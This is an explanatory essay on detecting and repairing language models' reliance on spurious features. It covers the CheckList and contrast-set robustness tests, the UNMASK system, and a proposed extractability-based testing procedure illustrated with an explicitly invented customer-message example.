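Rebalancing the fine-tuning data doesn't help when a model hasn't been fine-tuned for the task, as with the Llama 3.1 8B model whose diagnoses changed with the patient's gender. Such a model learned to rely on spurious features in earlier training, on data that its user usually can't edit. Instructions and counterexamples shifted which features Qwen3 relied on in the study of feature strength, but instructions worked badly on the clinical notes. When Sakib and colleagues (2026) told Llama to rely on clinical findings only, it corrected 12.9% of its errors but got 2.8% of its previously correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were far more common, the number of errors rose by 126. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers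 wrong.

Their own method changes only the final decision. It applies the model's output layer to the vectors from each layer in turn, which shows how strongly each one favours "yes" over "no". It then compares a fairly early layer with the last:

- If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the model's answer alone.
- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a set amount, it pushes the output further towards that answer.
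- If they agree on "yes" but the margin hasn't grown that much, it pushes the output towards "no".
- If they agree on "no" and the margin hasn't grown that much, it does nothing.

This corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong, a net gain of 201 correct answers. In most of the errors where the margin had grown, the layers already favoured the correct answer, but the model generated a different one. At least those errors arose in the step from representation to answer.

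The method doesn't use any information about gender, but it corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word and only 4.9% of those that didn't. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 25.1% to 21.5% on average, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. It rose for two of the 16 diseases. Most of the reliance on gender therefore remained after the repair. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

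## Using extractability to design robustness tests

Developers have to detect a model's reliance on a spurious feature before they can repair it, and existing methods mostly look for it after training. Extractability might help developers decide which features to test first, while they can still change the training data.

### Testing one skill at a time

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced, adapts the way engineers test ordinary software. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are skills, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are kinds of test:

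- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, often generated from a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]".
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

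The tester needs only the model's outputs, so the method works on commercial systems. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, failed on 84.8% of them, although it correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with negation in its ordinary validation set.

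People who already tested their models also benefited. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's service thought of about 30 tests and found many bugs they hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 people spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those working without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who received the list of skills found 5.5, and those who also received the templates found 6.2, so most of the improvement came from the list.

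The list is also the method's weakness, since a tester is unlikely to look for problems it doesn't suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list as a starting point. It covers skills a model should have, not the accidental correlations in a particular training set. A failed test also doesn't show which feature the model used instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that probes can replace such tests. Other researchers had trained a probe that identified names in BERT's vectors with 96.7% accuracy. But when Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in one of two duplicate questions, a fine-tuned BERT classified the pair as duplicates 35.1% of the time. A high probe score for one feature is weak evidence of how a model will behave, so a useful prediction has to compare that feature with its competitors.

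### Small edits that change the answer

A contrast set can expose reliance on a feature that nobody has identified. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples just enough to change the correct answer. One edit turned a reviewer's complaint that a film fails to connect with its audience into praise for how well it connects. The rest of the text stays largely the same, including most of its spurious features. A model that relies on one of those features will give both versions the same label, so it must get one of them wrong.

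They did this for ten datasets and measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

| Task and model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions, RoBERTa | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word, a parser | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

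Each film review had one edited version with the opposite label, so a model that got exactly one of the two right must have given both the same label. BERT gave both versions the same label for roughly a fifth of the reviews. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to read.

Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours of expert time for 1,000 examples, but parsing examples took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues stress that a failure shows the model is wrong near a particular example, but success on a few edits doesn't show that it is right about all the others. An edit can also change the spurious feature by accident. If an editor creates a contradiction by adding "not", a model that relies on "not" to predict contradiction will get the new example right.

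### Letting a language model propose the features

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search. Their system, UNMASK, looks for spurious features in a dataset, checks whether a classifier uses them, and then tries to repair the classifier. For MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether the hypothesis has over 1.5 times as many words as the premise.
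2. The system repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates, which reduced 625 proposals to 172. It tests whether each remaining pattern predicts a label, repeats the test on separate data, and keeps the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong. If the classifier still favours that label more than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the next stage.
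4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as used if the probability of its usual label falls by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.
5. The same lines of code sort the training data into groups for repairs such as last-layer retraining, so nobody has to label the groups by hand.

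The fourth stage confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are some of them, with the odds ratio measuring how strongly the pattern predicts the label:

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change in probability | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
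| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a correlation in the data did not reliably predict its effect on the model. Across all ten patterns, the published odds ratios and changes in probability have a rank correlation of about −0.3. Ten patterns are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a developer who tested them in order of odds ratio would have started with the only pattern that neither model was shown to use.

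"Neither" in that row may be too strong, because the test had only 27 usable examples and so about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The other figures may be too high, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. GPT-4o often removed several patterns in one edit, and an edit can't hold everything else fixed. Removing shared words, for instance, means paraphrasing, which can make the inference harder. A control edit that changes as many words but keeps the pattern would help separate the effect of losing the pattern from the effect of rewording. The labels were mostly sound, since a human reviewer agreed with 94 of 100.

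Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the system on sentiment datasets, where they expected it to confirm no patterns because words like "terrible" express the sentiment the model should detect. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, so it doesn't flag every strong correlation. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o would usually have had to replace one negative word with another. The result therefore shows that BERT doesn't need those particular words, but is weaker evidence of how it uses sentiment words in general.

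The best repair raised BERT's score on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the CivilComments data, last-layer retraining with the automatic groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as Kirichenko and colleagues reached with hand-labelled groups. The patterns covered six of the dataset's eight identity categories but missed "male" and "female". The advantage over simpler searches depended on the repair. With a product of experts, groups based on a plain list of predictive words did better (69.3% against 66.0%).

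A full search and its edits cost $9.54 in model fees. The system can also search data without a trained model. In one set of preference comparisons, it found that refusals containing an apology strongly predicted which answer was preferred, though this doesn't show that any reward model uses apologies.

UNMASK finds only patterns that someone could write as a short program, so it misses features such as tone or topic. A model must also be fine-tuned before UNMASK can confirm that it uses a feature. Extractability ought to predict differences like the one between BERT and RoBERTa, but nobody seems to have measured the codelengths of these ten patterns in the two models.

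### Predicting results before fine-tuning

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, used probes to predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. They studied five well-known models and 20 damaged versions, which they made by training four of the five further on scrambled text. They probed all 12 layers of each model for seven properties, such as verb tense and the depth of the syntactic tree, which gave 84 accuracies per model. For each of six tasks, they then looked for the three accuracies that best predicted the model's score after fine-tuning.

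The predictions had errors 42% to 81% smaller than those of predictions from random numbers. Probing took 0.7 hours of GPU time and 1.3 hours of CPU time, compared with about 30 GPU hours for fine-tuning. However, there are 95,284 ways to choose three accuracies from 84, and with only 25 models, some will fit well by chance. Zhu and colleagues used cross-validation for each fit but chose the best combination after seeing the results, so the improvement is probably overstated.

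The larger problem for robustness is that they predicted accuracy on ordinary validation data. The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues had nearly identical accuracy on such data but differed widely on conflict cases.

Another approach is to start fine-tuning and extrapolate. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible prediction into two parts:

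$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} + V(c), \qquad V(c) \approx Kc^{-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the amount of trial training, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ is the error that would remain even if the trial covered the whole run, and $V$ is the part that a longer trial can reduce. The constants $K$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task and the training method. Halving $V$ takes a trial twice as long if $\alpha$ is 1, and four times as long if $\alpha$ is 0.5. A developer should stop the trial when the improvement in the prediction no longer justifies another step of training. For some tasks a very short trial is enough, while for others most of the error is noise however long the trial lasts.

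A developer could apply this to accuracy on conflict cases, but a short trial might be misleading. The power law describes training once it has settled into a regular phase, and models can learn from counterexamples late. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, stopping when accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off would have made the models look more dependent on word overlap than they were after further training.

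A model's present behaviour can be an even worse guide to how it will respond to training. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of the same model on the same sample answers with the same random rewards. When the samples came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint improved by 4.5 points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. Since the samples and rewards were the same, the difference came from the starting models.

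No published study appears to have used extractability to predict the failures of a deployed system. The evidence comes from controlled tasks, many using generated sentences, in which relative extractability correlated with which feature a model used. The procedure below is therefore a proposal based on those results, and nobody has shown that it finds more failures than a good checklist does.

### A procedure based on extractability

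For a classifier with one target feature, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. **List candidate spurious features.** She can look at the instructions given to annotators, at words and formats that predict the label, and at patterns that a language model proposes. She should also include anything about the users or their messages that is likely to change after release.
2. **Measure codelengths on the pre-trained model.** For each candidate, she fine-tunes the model to detect the feature in examples without the target. For the target, she fine-tunes it on examples where the candidate doesn't help. She uses the same number of examples each time and divides the candidate's codelength by the target's to get $R$.
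3. **Count the counterexamples** to each candidate in the fine-tuning data, recording both their number and their share.
4. **Rank the risks.** A feature with a low $R$ and few counterexamples goes to the top. It moves up further if its correlation with the label is likely to change, or if the resulting errors would do serious harm.
5. **Write conflict cases** for the features at the top, including cases where the target appears without the spurious feature.
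6. **Fine-tune several times** with different random seeds and test every run, including the one she plans to release.
7. **Repeat the tests after each retraining.** New training data also requires a new count of counterexamples, and a new pre-trained model requires new codelengths.

The second step follows Lovering and colleagues, who let all the model's weights change when they measured codelength. It needs examples that have the spurious feature but not the target feature, which may be scarce in the original data. A program can generate them when the spurious feature is a matter of format, but for other features people have to write or find them. If each block of data doubles the total, measuring one codelength takes about as much training as a single run on the whole measurement set, because the classifiers train on a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the examples.

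The fifth step includes target-only cases to catch a model that has learned to require both features.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes a small language model on 20,000 labelled customer messages to flag urgent ones. The urgent messages are often short and in capital letters, and most come from one region where old equipment keeps breaking down. The messages don't state the region, so the model would have to infer it from place names and local expressions.

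The developer measures each feature on 4,000 messages, whose labels would take 4,000 bits to send without a classifier. Urgency takes 1,200 bits.

| Candidate | Codelength (bits) | $R$ | Counterexample rate | Counterexamples | Order of testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital letters | 204 | 0.17 | 0.1% | 20 | First |
| Region | 1,500 | 1.25 | 1% | 200 | Second |
| Length | 900 | 0.75 | 20% | 4,000 | Third |

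Capital letters are clearly the first feature to test, because they are much easier to learn than urgency and only 20 calm messages in capitals discourage the model from relying on them. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, the task with an $R$ of 0.19 needed a counterexample rate of 50%.

Length and region are harder to order. By $R$ alone, length is the greater risk, because it is easier to learn than urgency and region isn't. But the tasks of Cruz and colleagues with an $R$ of 0.57 and 0.65 needed counterexample rates of only 5% and 1%, so a rate of 20% is probably enough to keep the model from relying on length. Region has far fewer counterexamples, and its $R$ is close enough to 1 that measurement error could reverse its comparison with urgency. If the company plans to expand into other regions, the correlation will also change. Region therefore comes second, though another developer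 might reasonably disagree.

To test the effect of capital letters, the developer writes 200 calm messages, such as "Please send me a copy of my March invoice", and 200 urgent ones, such as "There's smoke coming out of the charger". She presents each one both in capitals and in ordinary type. This gives her conflict cases and agreeing cases with the same words, so any difference in accuracy must come from the capitals. With 200 messages of each kind, sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points either way.

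She then fine-tunes the model five times. Every run scores about 95% on the ordinary test set and 97% on the calm messages in ordinary type. On the same calm messages in capitals, the runs score 18%, 22%, 35%, 40% and 61%.

She could convert all messages to lower case, which removes the feature but also erases distinctions such as "US" and "us". Or she could add calm messages in capitals and urgent ones in ordinary type to the training data. Either way, she should also repeat the tests for region and length, because Khani and Liang showed that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another.

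Five good results would not have ruled out the problem. If one training run in five produces a model that relies heavily on capitals, the chance that none of five runs produces one is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With ten runs it is still 11%. So she has to test the particular model she releases.

### Objections and replies

**Nobody can list every feature.** In the example, the developer might never think of a signature that one team adds to its urgent messages. Contrast sets help because an editor can expose reliance on a feature without naming it. People can also label a random sample of messages received after release, which shows how often the model is wrong, though not why.

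Comparing the training runs can also provide clues. If five models with the same test score give different predictions for a message, some of them are probably using different features, so that message is worth a closer look. This comparison won't reveal a feature that all the runs follow. All 100 BERT runs did badly on passives, for example, so their agreement would have been misleading. The ranking therefore covers only the risks on the list, and a clean result isn't evidence that there are no others.

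Frozen probes and fine-tuned classifiers rank features differently, which is a good reason not to save compute by measuring codelength on frozen vectors. Measuring it while updating all the weights avoids the most obvious mismatch, but this still uses how the model learns each feature separately to predict which one it will rely on when they compete.

The more direct solution is to run a small contest between the two features. The developer fine-tunes the model on 1,000 urgent messages in capitals and 1,000 calm ones in ordinary type, then tests it on the conflict cases. She can repeat this with 20 counterexamples added, to match the number in her real data. She should match the number rather than the share, since the number mattered in the experiments with Qwen3. The contest shows which feature the model relies on under these conditions, so she doesn't need a theory of extractability to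 interpret the result.

For a single task, contests are probably the better choice. Testing 30 candidate features takes 30 contests or 31 codelengths, so measuring codelengths saves no work. Codelengths become useful when a company has many tasks that share the same candidates. With ten tasks, it would need 300 contests but only 40 codelengths, if one measurement per feature is accurate enough. It could then run contests only for the pairs that look risky.

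**Several features may interact.** A model might rely on capitals in short messages but not in long ones, and separate tests of capitals and length could miss this. With three candidate features, the developer can test every combination. If each feature is either present or absent, and each message is either urgent or not, there are 16 kinds of message, and 50 of each makes 800 messages.

This soon becomes impractical, because ten candidates would make 2,048 kinds. She would have to test only the 45 pairs, or just the pairs that often occur together. Ranking the candidates helps her choose pairs, but the evidence for ranking is weaker here because most of the comparisons involved only two features.

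Providers of closed models don't release the activations or the training data. A developer can still measure codelength with free weights if the provider lets her fine-tune the model and read the probability of each label. She can also count the counterexamples that matter for fine-tuning, because they are in her own data.

If the provider doesn't allow fine-tuning, she can measure the features on an open model instead. Feature rankings from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B largely carried over to four other open models, which suggests that a substitute would be informative. Nobody has shown that this extends to closed models, which may have been trained very differently. If the company only prompts the model, it has no fine-tuning data in which to count counterexamples. She can still use the ranking to decide what to test first, but to get evidence she has to run conflict cases on the model itself,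 as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the three commercial services.
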